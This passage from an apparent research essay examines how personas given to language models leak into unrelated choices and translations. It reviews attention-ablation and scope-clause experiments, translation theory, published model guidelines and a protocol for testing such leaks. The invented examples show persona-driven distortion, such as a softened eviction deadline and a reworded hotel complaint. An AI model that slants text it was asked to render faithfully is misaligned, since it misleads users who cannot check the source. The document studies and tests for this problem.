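Ren and colleagues tested whether the models had misunderstood "no consistent leaning" by giving them the same description and asking which preference it stated. In 515 of 800 comparisons on the new questions, the model correctly reported the lack of preference at least 90 percent of the time, but its choices still shifted by more than the threshold. Checking that a model understands an instruction is therefore a poor test of whether it will follow it.

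The researchers then measured how much this could change an experiment's results. Simulated investors with no colour preference chose between a volatile fund and a stable one. The researchers described the colour of each fund's brochure only in words and stated in the prompt that the colours were random. When the volatile fund had the vivid brochure, risk-loving investors chose it 95.0 percentage points more often than cautious ones did. When the researchers swapped the colours, the difference was 69.5 points, so an irrelevant label had changed the measured effect of risk attitude by 25.5 points.

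That figure is an average of five very different results. The change was 53.6 points for OLMo-2, 49.9 for Qwen3 and 25.6 for Gemma-2, but only 1.6 for Qwen2.5 and −3.2 for Mistral. Telling the models to ignore the colours reduced the average to 17.9 points but barely helped OLMo-2. Averaging the two colour arrangements didn't fully solve the problem either, giving an effect of about 82 points, compared with 98 when the brochures had no colours.

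### How the persona reaches the choice

Language models use attention to draw information from earlier text as they process each new piece. Ren and colleagues considered two ways a liking for risk could affect the choice of phone case. The model might mix the two traits while reading the description, so that its representation of "no consistent leaning" already includes some of the liking for risk. Or it might read the description correctly and then draw on the risk trait when comparing tangerine with pewter.

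The researchers tested each route by blocking the attention it depends on. Blocking the first reduced the shift in one of five models and increased it in the other four. Blocking the second cut the shift by 72.1 to 87.8 percent, and the models could still report the lack of preference almost perfectly. Blocking randomly chosen connections had weak or inconsistent effects. So in these models, the persona mostly has its effect while the model is evaluating the options. In a possibly related finding, *OP-Bench* (2026) reports that chatbots that remember their users attended more to stored memories than to the user's question, even after adjusting for length.

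The model needs the second route to choose a sales region, so blocking the whole route is not a usable repair. The researchers instead tried blocking only the attention heads (the small units that attention is divided among) that contributed most to the leak. The table gives averages for the five models. The last column shows what share of the risk trait's effect remained on choices that do involve risk, where it is meant to apply.

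| Heads blocked | Distance on unrelated choices | Intended effect kept |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.328 | 99.7% |
| Top 5% | 0.226 | 90.4% |
| Top 10% | 0.161 | 70.9% |
| Top 20% | 0.096 | 51.8% |
| All | 0.065 | 2.9% |

No setting gave all five models both a small leak and a strong intended effect.

A definite preference works differently. It doesn't stop the model from looking back at the risk trait, but gives it a much stronger reason to choose one option. The effect is easiest to see in the formula for a choice between two options. Let α be how strongly the model favours tangerine whichever persona it has, and let η be the persona's pull, which adds to α for one user and subtracts from it for the other. The logistic function σ(*s*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ) turns these scores into probabilities, so the distance is

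TV = |σ(α + η) − σ(α − η)|

Suppose the pull η is 1. If the model has no other reason to prefer either option, α is 0 and the probability of tangerine rises by 0.46, from 0.27 to 0.73. If the user strongly prefers muted colours and α is −6, the same pull raises the probability only from 0.001 to 0.007, because the model was already almost certain not to choose tangerine. In the real models, a definite preference made α large in magnitude and also weakened the pull. When the user declares no preference, the model has no reason to choose either option, so the persona can still determine the choice.

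As a side effect, stating a definite user preference for muted colours made some models less willing to choose the risky sales region, and Qwen3 kept only 82 percent of the intended effect. The association between risk and colour had leaked in the opposite direction, from colour to risk.

### Limits, defaults and bans

Ren and colleagues tested scope clauses and several similar instructions on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6. The personas were risk-seeking, flamboyant or frugal, and the tasks included rating designs and choosing how to word a message. They examined 31 combinations of model, persona and task in which the persona clearly affected the answer. They counted an instruction as successful if it removed at least 70 percent of that influence and kept at least 60 percent of the intended effect.

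| Instruction added | Successes out of 31 |
|---|---|
| The trait applies only to certain decisions, and other choices should be ordinary | 23 |
| Use ordinary preferences for a list of named tasks | 15 |
| Use ordinary preferences for unrelated choices | 14 |
| The trait applies only to certain decisions | 13 |
| Do not let the trait affect unrelated choices | 5 |
| A label on the question saying that it is not a risk decision | 4 |

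The ban did much worse than the instructions that offered a default, which fits the explanation above. A ban rules out one reason for choosing but doesn't supply another. For the risk-seeking and frugal personas, a default alone and a default with a limit each succeeded in 14 of 18 cases. But for the flamboyant persona, whose description already covered style, the default with a limit succeeded in 9 of 13 cases and the default alone in none.

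These counts are rough. The researchers chose the exact rule for success after two earlier versions of the analysis, and the rule counted a few cases as successes even though the instruction had removed much less than 70 percent of the shift in actual choices.

The researchers then tested whether the best combination would keep working throughout a conversation. Each of eight models had ten conversations of ten turns, with a risk-seeking persona and ordinary shopping questions as filler. The scope clause was "This disposition applies only to decisions that themselves involve risk or money", and the next sentence gave the person ordinary, understated preferences otherwise. At turns 1, 5 and 10, they asked six questions about things like ringtones and fonts, without letting the answers affect the rest of the conversation. The table shows how many percentage points more often each model chose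 the showy option than when it had no information about the user.

| Model | No clause, turns 1 / 5 / 10 | With clause, turns 1 / 5 / 10 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 80 / 80 / 82 | 33 / 32 / 37 |
| GPT-5.5 | 100 / 87 / 92 | 0 / 20 / 7 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 83 / 77 / 72 | 43 / 12 / 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100 / 100 / 93 | 0 / 0 / −7 |
| GLM-5.2 | 63 / 57 / 55 | −13 / −15 / −18 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 93 / 93 / 92 | 22 / 45 / 52 |
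| Nemotron 3 Super | 90 / 57 / 45 | −10 / −2 / −8 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Pro | 70 / 62 / 67 | 18 / 18 / 2 |

The clause reduced the leak in all eight models at every measurement, and the persona still affected decisions about risk, as it should. But only Gemini, GLM and Nemotron stayed below the researchers' limit of 5 points throughout. Four of the five failures were already present at turn 1, before any conversation, so forgetting can't explain them. Qwen's leak grew as the conversation went on, while Kimi's disappeared.

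The three successes were also only partial. The limit applied only to shifts towards the showy option, and all three models moved more than 5 points the other way at some stage. They followed the clause's default and became plainer than a model with no persona. If the aim is to leave the choice as it would have been without the persona, none of the eight models passed at all three turns. But each figure comes from only 60 answers, so 5 points is a difference of three answers, and some of the smaller shifts may be due to chance.

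### The same problem in written letters

*BenchPreS* (Yoon, Hong and colleagues, 2026) studied letters that a chatbot writes for a user whose preferences it has stored. The preferences covered role, style, tone, favourite markers such as emojis, and nickname. The letters went to recipients such as tax officials and loan officers, and three annotators had agreed which preferences would be appropriate in each letter.

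All the models could list the stored preferences perfectly, but they often applied them where they didn't belong. One explained a user's rental history to a tenant screening company in the voice of a comedian. The researchers then added an instruction to apply preferences only where appropriate. The table shows how often four models used a preference they should have left out. Another language model judged the responses, and it agreed with human annotators 89 percent of the time.

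| Model | Ordinary prompt | With the instruction |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 86.5% | 12.8% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 61.2% | 40.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 53.0% | 14.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.0% | 21.5% |

The instruction reduced the use of preferences that did belong in the letters by less than 4 points in every model. This is much better than the ban's result in Ren and colleagues' experiment. One possible reason is that formal letters have strong conventions, which guide a model in writing to a loan officer once it leaves out the comedian. A model told to ignore risk has no comparable guide to choosing a phone case. Even in the best result, one in eight inappropriate preferences still appeared in the letters.

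### What would have to hold for translation

None of these experiments involved translation, summarization or transcription, so applying their results to such tasks is an inference. Ren and colleagues tested simulated choices in English, mostly between two options. Their evidence about attention comes only from open-weight models with 24 to 32 billion parameters, and larger commercial models may work differently.

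The task also differs. The researchers told the model to choose on behalf of the person described, so it made sense for the model to look back at the description. A user who asks Rosa, the columnist, to translate a sentence hasn't asked for the wording Rosa would prefer. The result would apply here only if a model drew on the persona while choosing words, even though the task gives it no reason to.

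The source would also have to leave the choice open. In the phone case question, the model had only the persona to guide its choice, but a translation comes with a text that settles most of the wording. In the terms of the formula, *aprobó* strongly favors "passed" over "rammed through", and a modest effect from Rosa would rarely change the outcome. Another experiment by Ren and colleagues supports this. When the prompt named the one trait that should decide the question and gave the user a definite preference on it, the other trait changed the choice by no more than 0.003 on average. If a model treats the source as the deciding factor in the same way, personas should have little effect on most of a translation.

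The risk would then be greatest where the source allows two about equally good wordings and the model associates one of them with the persona. Rosa has no obvious reason to prefer "in spite of" to "despite", but for *denunciar*, "condemned" suits a combative columnist better than "gave notice of ending". Even a slight bias toward the persona could decide the translation if the context doesn't settle which meaning is intended.

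A scope clause would have the same weakness. "Do not let the character affect translations" is a ban, and it would not help the model choose between two readings of *denunciar*. It would also add another rule, and Ji and colleagues found that personas made all eight of their models worse at following rules. An instruction to translate *denunciar* as "condemned" whenever the context is unclear would probably stop Rosa from affecting the choice, because the choice would be made in advance, but it would sometimes be wrong.

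## Where a persona should stop

Writing a clear scope clause requires a clear idea of what the persona should leave alone. Experiments can measure how well models follow the clause, but they can't determine what to put in it. Translators have long argued about how much freedom they have, whom they answer to and whether they can keep themselves out of a text. Most of their answers, though about people, also apply to a model with a persona.

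### Source, reader and purpose

Gideon Toury, who studied how translators behave in practice, called their most basic decision the initial norm. *How are translation norms negotiated?* explains that a translator can lean towards the source text, which gives what Toury called an adequate translation, or towards the language and conventions of the new readers, which gives an acceptable one. For example, a Spanish lease may mention a *fianza*, the deposit that Spanish law requires. An adequate translation might keep the Spanish word, while an acceptable one would say "deposit", although deposits in England come with different rules.

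Either way, the reason for the wording lies outside the translator. Rosa's distrust of ministers comes from neither the Spanish text nor the habits of English readers, so a translation shaped by it doesn't fit on Toury's scale. But Toury mostly wanted to describe translation, not set rules for it. If a model softens insults in nine translations out of ten, his method can record the pattern without showing that the softening is right.

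Andrew Chesterman distinguished professional norms, which govern how competent translators work, from expectancy norms, which come from what readers expect a translation to be like, and he ranked expectancy norms higher. This ranking counts against persona leaks, because someone who pastes a landlord's letter into a chatbot expects the landlord's message without the chatbot's mood added. The argument would weaken if people got used to chatbots whose personas affected everything they wrote.

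Chesterman's "Proposal for a Hieronymic Oath" (2001) depends less on what readers expect. The oath takes its name from St Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin, and its form from the oath doctors swear. Translators would promise, among other things, to follow clients' instructions, not to represent their sources unfairly, and to tell clients about problems they couldn't resolve. The second promise allows a free translation, but not "rammed" for *aprobó* in a news report. The third suggests that when the context doesn't settle the meaning of *denunciar*, a model should give both readings and let the user find out which one the minister meant, rather than let the persona influence the choice.

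In skopos theory, named after the Greek word for an aim, Hans Vermeer argued that a translator can't choose a method before knowing what the translation is for. A judge needs every clause of a lease, while a tenant may only want to know when the rent is due, so a translation that serves one may be useless to the other. Vermeer accepted close imitation of the source as one possible purpose, so his theory isn't a general argument for free translation. It does imply that anyone who calls a translation "faithful" should say what it is for.

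Vermeer's theory concerns the purpose of a translation, which can differ from the purpose of the chatbot that produces it. A player who pastes a lease into a games company's chatbot wants to understand the lease, even if they came for the jokes. The company might still use the theory to defend a translation in pirate English, since its chatbot exists only to amuse people. Purpose alone can't settle the matter when the company and the player want different things.

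Christiane Nord added a duty of loyalty to deal with such conflicts, making the translator responsible to the author and the readers as well as the client. If only the client's purpose counted, a client could order a translation that made the author appear to hold the opposite view. Loyalty is a relation between people, unlike faithfulness, which is a relation between two texts. A translator can adapt a great deal and remain loyal, as long as the translation doesn't misrepresent the author or mislead readers about what kind of translation it is. For a chatbot, this means that the wishes of the operator (the business that deploys the model) count, but so do those of the person who wrote the letter and the person who has to act on it.

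Working translators also have to consider their own position. *How are translation norms negotiated?* reports interviews with translators of official Chinese texts, and argues that they uphold norms by weighing risks. One called literal translation "a safer choice for staff translators". Another had been asked to translate an official's title as "Governor" instead of "Secretary of the Provincial Party Committee", a different post that normally outranks the governor in China. The instruction was explicit and came from someone entitled to give it, but following it would have misled foreign readers about who held power in the province. Explaining what is wrong with this requires Nord's loyalty to the reader as well as Vermeer's purpose.

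### Translators who cannot disappear

Court interpreters work under stricter rules. The code of the US National Association of Judiciary Interpreters and Translators requires them to preserve the whole message, including its register, style and tone, and to remain impartial. An interpreter who finds a witness offensive must therefore make the witness sound equally offensive in English. A practical reason for these rules is that often nobody else in the room can check the interpretation. Most people who ask a chatbot for a translation can't check it either, because they can't read the original.

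Several scholars doubt that any translator can meet this standard completely. In *The Translator's Invisibility* (1995), Lawrence Venuti argues that readers praise translations so fluent that they read like originals. Fluency hides the translator's decisions and tends to replace what was foreign in the text with what is familiar to its new readers. Language models write very fluently, so their users have little reason to suspect that a decision was made. For example, "The government rammed the law through" reads as smoothly as "The government passed the law."

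Maria Tymoczko (2003) questioned the common image of the translator as someone standing between two cultures, because a translator always speaks from some position. McLaughlin and Muñoz-Basols (2016), in *Ideology, censorship and translation across genres*, quote her view that a translation's ideology lies partly in "the voicing and stance of the translator", as well as in the source and in what the text means to its audience. A persona instruction specifies little besides voicing and stance, so on Tymoczko's account it can bring an ideology into a translation without changing the facts.

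Mona Baker argues in *Translation and Conflict* (2006) that people understand events through narratives, which translators strengthen or weaken through the labels they choose, the texts they select and the material they put around a translation, such as titles, prefaces and notes. An accurate translation can therefore still serve one side of a conflict. If Rosa introduces a perfectly translated speech with "Here is the minister's latest excuse", the reader will approach it with suspicion.

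### If no translation is neutral

Someone could defend personas by arguing that no translation is neutral. In *Ideology and translation*, Baumgarten treats power and ideology as preconditions of all language use, so that translation both shapes them and is shaped by them. If so, a translation made without a persona has the stance of the default assistant, which seems neutral only because people are used to it. On this view, replacing that assistant with Rosa exchanges one stance for another and does no new harm. It might even be more honest, since Rosa's opinions are on display.

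Much of this is right. Toury himself expected changes in even the most source-oriented translation. A French translator has to choose between *tu* and *vous*, and anyone writing about a disputed territory has to call it something. Such changes don't have to be political. According to McLaughlin and Muñoz-Basols, Jeroen Vandaele compared a chapter by the philosopher Michel Foucault with three translations and found that changes in syntax made Foucault sound like the author of an instruction book. Models also have baseline biases, and a persona can sometimes reduce them. A company that removes its persona from translations shouldn't advertise the results as neutral.

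However, the conclusion doesn't follow. Translators must sometimes choose between words, but some choices are better than others. A translator can render *aprobó* as "passed" or "approved", but not as "rammed through". Having a choice in a few places doesn't justify making changes in the rest of the text, where the source is clear.

Even where the source text allows more than one translation, some reasons for a choice are better than others. A translator who picks "condemned" for *denunciar* can point to the next paragraph, the ministry's usual vocabulary or what the client needs, and someone who disagrees can examine those reasons. "Rosa dislikes ministers" gives them nothing to examine, because it would be true whatever the minister had done.

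Readers also need to know about a choice before they can allow for it. A published translation usually carries the translator's name, and a reader can compare it with another version. A chatbot's user often can't see the system prompt, and a colleague who receives the translation by email may not know that Rosa exists. Rosa's opinions look like the journalist's in the translation, so the defence that they are on display holds only for the conversation.

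A persona also pushes many texts in the same direction. If a newspaper employs twenty translators, some of their habits offset each other. If it sends everything through one chatbot, a single sentence in the system prompt can affect every article. The newspaper could avoid that influence by deleting the sentence, whereas it could never remove all of its translators' opinions.

The only part of the defence that survives is an argument for openness. If a reader knows about Rosa and asks for the news as she would translate it, the slant is a requested adaptation and deceives nobody. Venuti wanted translators to become more visible, and Baker wanted them to take responsibility for the narratives they help to spread. Neither supports a translator who uses the claim that everyone is biased as an excuse.

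### What OpenAI and Anthropic have written

OpenAI's Model Spec, as described earlier, tells models to make only the requested changes when transforming text. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) also limits personalization in OpenAI's own products, such as ChatGPT. Personalization may override only the rules that the spec classes as guidelines. The rule about transforming text isn't one of them, so choosing a cynical personality from a menu shouldn't make ChatGPT's translations cynical. OpenAI encourages developers who build on its models to follow the same principle but doesn't require it.

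Two of the document's examples separate style from substance. In one, a developer tells a shop's assistant to adapt its style to a customer's stated preferences but to ignore any that would affect the substance of its behaviour. The customer wants every reply to end with thanks for shopping at Acme, and also wants any shipping discount they ask for. The correct reply refuses free shipping and then thanks the customer. OpenAI also marks a reply that leaves out the thanks as a violation, so the model can't simply ignore all the preferences.

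The other example is even closer to a persona leak. A user listening to facts about Mount Everest asks the model to continue in a Nepalese accent. The model should state the mountain's height in that accent and change nothing else. A reply that begins "Yes, my friend!" and mentions brave sherpas is a violation because the accent has changed the content.

The line between manner and content is harder to draw in a translation. It is easy to class free shipping as substance and a closing thank-you as style, but an editor might call the difference between "passed" and "rammed through" a matter of tone, while the government in question would call it substance. In speech, a persona can also leak through the voice even when the words are accurate. If a cheerful voice interprets an angry waiter word for word, the diner gets every word but misses the anger, which was part of the message.

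The Model Spec also has a disclosure rule for legal restrictions that could serve as a pattern for personas. When local law forces a model to leave something out of an answer, the model must tell the user what type of information it removed and why. It must also identify anything it added.

OpenAI has since revised the document. Its notes on the August 2026 version mention teenagers' relationships with the assistant, false premises, the limits of a model's abilities and some small changes, but not personas or transformed text. According to the notes, users can now choose ChatGPT's base style and tone and adjust traits such as warmth and the use of emojis.

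Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lets operators give Claude a persona with a different name and personality. It compares Claude to a good actor, whose own values stay the same from one part to the next. Anthropic also wants Claude to interpret requests neither too literally nor too liberally, and by default to prefer neutral terms to loaded ones on political topics. These principles all count against a slanted translation, but the persona's voice can still carry over into the wording even when Claude's values stay the same.

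### Three candidate rules

The simplest rule is that the persona governs the talk around a translation and never the translation itself. This rule follows the interpreters' codes and resembles a custom in publishing. For example, Orwell explained his attitude to the Soviet Union in a preface to the 1947 Ukrainian edition of *Animal Farm*, where readers could tell it apart from the story. A developer can check the rule fairly easily because it divides the output into two parts.

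The rule doesn't account for a risk that Baker's work shows, which is that a remark outside the text can mislead a reader as badly as a wrong word inside it. So although the persona can speak freely around the text, it must not misdescribe the source. The rule also gives no guidance on legitimate adaptation, such as when a teacher wants a news story retold for nine-year-olds and the text itself has to change.

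A second rule would allow such changes only when the translation brief explicitly asks for them. This is roughly Vermeer's position, plus the Model Spec's requirement that the instruction be explicit. Under this rule, "You are a sharp-tongued columnist" would not count as an instruction to make translations sharp-tongued. However, the rule gives a great deal of power to whoever writes the brief. The official who wanted "Governor" gave an explicit instruction, so the rule would have allowed it.

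The third rule requires the model to disclose any adaptation. It draws on Nord's idea of loyalty to the reader and would have revealed the change of title. The rule is limited because a model can disclose only what it can report. The model can tell someone who asked for a simpler version that the translation is simpler, but if Rosa's outlook decided its choice between two near-synonyms, it may have no record of that. Disclosure therefore can't make up for a leak. Notices also tend to get lost, because people copy the translation without the note.

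The rules work best together. By default, the persona stays out of the text. An explicit brief can change the text, and when it does, readers should be able to find out. Who has the right to give that brief is still an open question.

### A notice, a joke and a house style

The three invented examples below are requests to chatbots with personas. The notice goes to a friendly assistant, the joke to Rosa, and the hotel review to a booking site's chatbot whose operator prefers positive language.

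| Source | Plain translation | If the persona affects the text |
|---|---|---|
| *El inquilino deberá abandonar la vivienda antes del 30 de junio.* | "The tenant must leave the property before 30 June." | "You'll want to be out by the end of June!" |
| *¿Qué hace una abeja en el gimnasio? ¡Zumba!* | "What does a bee do at the gym? Zumba!" | "What does a minister do at the gym? Run from questions!" |
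| *La habitación era ruidosa.* | "The room was noisy." | "The room was lively." |

The notice is the easiest case. The friendly version turns an obligation into advice and moves the deadline. A tenant who leaves on 30 June would meet the friendly version's deadline of the end of the month but miss the landlord's by a day. The persona should stay out of the translation entirely. It can offer sympathy afterwards or suggest that the tenant get legal advice, but adding "Don't worry, these letters are usually a formality" would mislead the tenant even if the translation were accurate. If the tenant asks for the notice in simple words, the model should simplify it without changing the obligation or the date, and ideally show the full translation as well.

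The joke is harder because a literal translation destroys it. *Zumba* is both an exercise class and the Spanish for "buzzes", and an English reader would recognise only the class. A strict rule that only an explicit brief may change the text would leave the user with an accurate sentence that isn't funny. Vermeer's approach works better. People usually translate a joke to make someone laugh, so a version such as "What class does a bee take at the gym? Buzzercise!" is truer to the original than a word-for-word one. One of the interviewed Chinese translators reasoned similarly when asked about rewriting sources, remarking that "the premier just wanted to amuse his audience".

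This freedom comes from the joke, though, not the persona, since a translator with no persona would also have to invent a new pun. Rosa uses it to replace the bee with a minister, but nothing in the original calls for one. A useful check is whether the change would still make sense with a different persona. Unlike the minister, "Buzzercise" would. The model could also add a line explaining that the Spanish pun depends on the word for buzzing, which would help a user who is learning Spanish.

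The operator in the hotel review example has good reasons to want control over the wording. Companies spend money on a consistent voice, and human translators have always worked with their clients' style guides. Plain English is a style too, so the operator could fairly ask why OpenAI's or Anthropic's default should be the only one allowed. The operator also knows its customers better than the model's developer does. A reading app for children, for instance, may need every text in short sentences, whoever wrote it. OpenAI accepts much of this reasoning, aiming to give developers broad latitude and trusting that those who restrict their users excessively will do worse in an open market.

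Customers can punish a company only for faults they notice, so the market corrects an annoying chatbot more reliably than a mistranslation. A guest who reads "The room was lively" in a translated review and then lies awake until three may blame the reviewer. The market therefore gives customers the least protection against the hidden errors that persona leaks cause.

How far a persona should shape a translation depends largely on whose words are being translated. The operator is both author and client for its own menus, help pages and advertisements, so it can have them translated in any voice it likes as long as the facts stay right. A guest's review belongs to the guest. The operator may still decide on conventions that don't change the guest's claims, such as spelling, date formats and perhaps the formal or informal "you". It shouldn't turn "noisy" into "lively", even by explicit instruction,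 because the guest would then appear to recommend a room they had complained about.

A label such as "adapted to our house style" wouldn't fix this, because readers would know that something had changed but couldn't work out that the room was noisy. A useful disclosure has to be specific enough for readers to correct for the change, or include a link to the original. An operator that doesn't want to publish the complaint can leave the review untranslated or remove it under its review policy, which at least avoids attributing to the guest something they didn't say.

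The children's app falls between these cases. Shortening someone else's sentences does change the text, but the change is meant to help the reader, and the app can disclose it once where parents and teachers will see it. An app that simplified "The government passed the law despite the protests" to "The government made a new rule" would need more care, because the new sentence omits the protests.

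### Keeping the persona away from the text

The simplest way for an operator to build these limits into a product is a scope clause, which takes one sentence and can be used with any model that accepts a system prompt. But the persona's description stays in the model's context while it translates, and in the tests on everyday choices described earlier, some of the persona still showed in most models' responses.

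A separate model call keeps the persona description out of a translation. When a user asks for one, the operator's software sends the source text, the target language, and a short brief to a model with no persona in its prompt. The software then inserts the result into the chatbot's reply, and the chatbot writes only the words around it, in persona. The software should insert the translation because the chatbot could alter it while copying.

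If Rosa writes the brief, the second model may be asked to "translate the ministry's latest outrage", which would reintroduce the persona's opinion. The software could avoid this by passing on the user's own words. The second model still needs the facts of the situation, such as who is talking to whom, but not the character. The main drawbacks are a second call for each translation and some delay, which matters most in live interpreting.

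Both the separate call and any more elaborate scheme depend on recognising which requests to treat differently. In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) trained models to make a similar decision themselves, because expert personas harmed factual recall. On MMLU, a large multiple-choice test of general knowledge, a model answered 71.6 percent of questions correctly without a persona, 68.0 percent with a five-word one and 66.3 percent with a long one. Longer personas improved writing style and the refusal of dangerous requests more than shorter ones did, so shortening them would have lost some of the benefit.

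Their system, PRISM, needs no outside data beyond a set of domain names and a template for personas. Training has five steps:

1. The model invents questions suited to each of 12 personas, such as a mathematician, a writer and a safety monitor.
2. It answers each question twice, with the persona and without.
3. It compares the two answers, then compares them again in the opposite order. The persona's answer wins only if the model prefers it both times.
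4. A small switch, or gate, learns to predict from the question alone whether the persona's answer would win.
5. An add-on of the LoRA type learns to produce the winning answers without the persona in the prompt.

The gate computes a number between 0 and 1 from the model's internal state after its first layer:

R(x) = σ(W · h(x))

Here *h*(*x*) is the state at the last piece of the question, *W* is a set of learned weights, and σ is the logistic function from the previous section. If *R* is at least 0.5, the add-on is active while the model answers. Otherwise the original model answers alone. The add-on changes only the later layers, so the gate's input is the same whether or not the add-on is active.

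Hu and colleagues tested PRISM on five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each cell in the table gives the score with no persona, then with an expert persona matched to the task, then with PRISM. The overall score averages 15 categories on a scale of 0 to 100. "Extraction", scored out of 10, covers tasks such as pulling specific information from a text.

| Model | Overall | MMLU, percent correct | Extraction |
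|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.8 / 72.2 / 73.5 | 71.7 / 69.0 / 71.7 | 6.15 / 6.35 / 6.70 |
| Mistral-7B | 79.9 / 71.4 / 81.5 | 59.8 / 58.4 / 59.8 | 8.98 / 6.25 / 8.91 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 64.6 / 70.3 | 68.4 / 46.3 / 68.4 | 5.55 / 7.20 / 7.20 |
| R1-Llama-8B | 49.1 / 49.6 / 50.0 | 53.1 / 50.5 / 52.7 | 7.61 / 6.80 / 7.65 |
| R1-Qwen-7B | 50.5 / 44.9 / 50.6 | 52.6 / 34.4 / 52.6 | 7.00 / 6.90 / 7.05 |

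PRISM had the best overall score for every model, and its gate prevented almost all of the damage to general knowledge, which was severe for Llama. On Qwen, the same kind of add-on without a gate cut the MMLU score to 67.4 percent. With the gate, only about 6 percent of MMLU questions activated the add-on, compared with 73 to 78 percent of the dangerous requests. For the last two models, which were trained for step-by-step reasoning, the gate sent at least 97.6 percent of all questions to the original model, so PRISM had hardly any effect.

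Avoiding the harm sometimes also meant losing the benefit. A matched persona raised Llama's refusal rate for dangerous requests from 52.9 to 62.0 percent, but with PRISM the rate stayed at 52.9 percent.

Extraction is the closest of these tasks to one bound to a source text, and the persona's effect on it varied between models. Mistral's score fell by 2.73 points, Llama's rose by 1.65 and R1-Qwen's barely changed. The category has only ten questions, and another language model marked the answers. Mistral's scores also look odd, because it far outscored the other models on the conversational tasks without a persona but fell to about their level with one. A difference in how the answers were produced or marked may therefore have exaggerated the persona's harm. Hu and colleagues included no tasks involving translation, summaries or transcripts.

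PRISM's gate would also need different training before anyone used it for such work. It currently learns whether the model rates the answer written with the persona above the one written without it. The model might well rate the livelier of two translations higher, and the gate would then learn to switch the persona on for texts where it should stay off. An operator would have to train the gate to predict whether the output is supposed to follow a source. That is probably easier to predict, since the first word of a request like "Translate this letter" makes it clear.

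Such a gate would still make mistakes. If it wrongly activated the persona as often as Qwen's did on MMLU, the model would process about one document in seventeen in character. The gate also makes only one decision per request, which doesn't suit a message like "Translate this speech, Rosa, and tell me what you think of it." The software would have to split that message, send the speech to a model without a persona, and let Rosa answer the rest.

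Customers of commercial models usually can't install a gate inside the model, but they can put a simple classifier in front of it to trigger the separate call. This wouldn't remove a personality that training has built into the weights, because the second call would go to the same model. An operator worried about this could send its translations to a different model, after checking that model's tendencies too.

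## How to test a system for persona leaks

An operator who adds a scope clause or sends translations to a separate model still needs to check that the persona no longer affects the translations. The test below works on any system whose prompt the tester can change, and uses translation as its main example.

1. Collect about 200 source texts and decide how large a leak would matter.
2. Process every text under each of the conditions in the table below. Use a fresh conversation each time, keep the model version and settings the same, and mix up the order.
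3. Repeat the run without a persona to find the noise floor.
4. Hide which output came from which condition, then compare the outputs with each other and with the source.
5. Subtract the noise floor and calculate the margin of error.

### Texts and conditions

The sources should include dull texts such as leases and dishwasher manuals, emotional ones such as complaints and condolence letters, and political ones from opposing sides. Some political texts should attack the people the persona dislikes, and others should praise them. Otherwise, a persona like Rosa the columnist could seem faithful just because she agrees with the writers.

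The texts also have to be hard enough to produce errors. In *M-GATE*, Burkert, Peljak-Łapińska and Zelený (2026) had models translate English sentences into other languages and back. Recent models had little trouble with idioms, numbers and dates, but they often lost track of who had done what. "She dismissed his concerns" might come back as "the concerns were dismissed". A model with a political persona could make the same kind of change to protect a minister, so reports of disputes between two people make good test material. The test should include a few easy sentences to confirm that the software works.

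| Condition | What the model receives | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| No persona, run twice | Only the instructions that all conditions share | The noise floor |
| Irrelevant persona | A name and a favourite colour | The effect of any extra text |
| Stylistic persona | A cheerful pirate | Leaks of manner |
| Two opposed political personas | Rosa, and an equally sharp-tongued columnist who trusts the government | Leaks of outlook |
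| Persona's voice requested | Rosa, and a user who asks for the translation in her voice | Whether the persona works at all |

The political personas should differ only in their politics. If both make a translation harsher, their sharp tongues are the likelier cause.

Without the last condition, a tester who finds no leak can't tell whether the model kept Rosa out of the translation or ignored her altogether. Some ordinary outputs will match a persona's style by chance, so the voice has to appear clearly more often when it is requested. In a pilot for *PersonaFactory* (2026), the intended style was recognisable in 71.1 percent of replies when the model had a persona, and in 25.4 percent when the prompt described only the user.

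Writing each persona in two or three ways is also worthwhile. *Personas Differ from Native-Language Generation* (2026) compares three wordings of one kind of persona. Most effects kept their direction, but their size depended on the wording.

### Finding the noise floor

At temperature zero, a model is meant to always choose the most likely next word, but its outputs can still vary. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent two small models the same prompts 20 or 30 times. At temperature zero, GPT-4o mini gave about one distinct answer for every four runs. At 0.7, a more typical setting, nearly every answer was different.

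Burkert and colleagues explain that hardware rounds its calculations slightly differently depending on how many requests it is handling. This can reverse the ranking of two words that are almost equally likely. A persona probably also has the most influence when words are this close, so noise and leaks are likely to appear in the same places. The test should use the same temperature as the product.

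Tools such as *LLMbench* (2026) can send one prompt up to 20 times and report how much the outputs overlap. But overlap in wording falls when "despite" becomes "in spite of" and barely changes when a "not" disappears, even though only the second edit changes the meaning. If the test counts changes of meaning, the noise floor (the variation between runs of the same prompt) has to be measured in changes of meaning too.

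### Why a quality score can miss a leak

Automatic quality scores are easy to compute, but they combine differences that a leak test has to separate. *A BLEU-Based Evaluation of ChatGPT's Chinese-to-English Translation* (He and Ghassemiazghandi, 2025) reports how three experienced translators rated ChatGPT's English version of a Chinese government report. They gave it 5.53 out of 6 for fluency and coherence but only 4.43 for cultural and ideological accuracy. Its BLEU scores were low, but BLEU measures word overlap with a reference translation, so it can't show whether mistranslated political terms or harmless rewording lowered the scores.

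Havaldar, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Style Alignment in Cross-Cultural Translation*, examined what happens to tone. They trained a separate scorer for each language to rate politeness, intimacy or formality from 0 to 1, using texts that native speakers had rated. They then measured how well the scores of the originals matched those of the translations:

A = r(C₁(x), C₂(T(x)))

Here *x* is a source text, *T*(*x*) is its translation, C₁ and C₂ are the scorers for the two languages, and *r* is the correlation across all the texts. A perfect match would give 1. Google Translate did best, with an average of 0.58.

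The translations drifted towards a neutral style, and their politeness scores varied less than those of native texts. The standard deviation of the scores was 0.23 for texts by Spanish speakers but 0.17 for English texts translated into Spanish. For Japanese it fell from 0.20 to 0.09, and for Chinese from 0.20 to 0.13. Some of this narrowing may come from the scorers, which were trained on native writing and might give translations middling scores.

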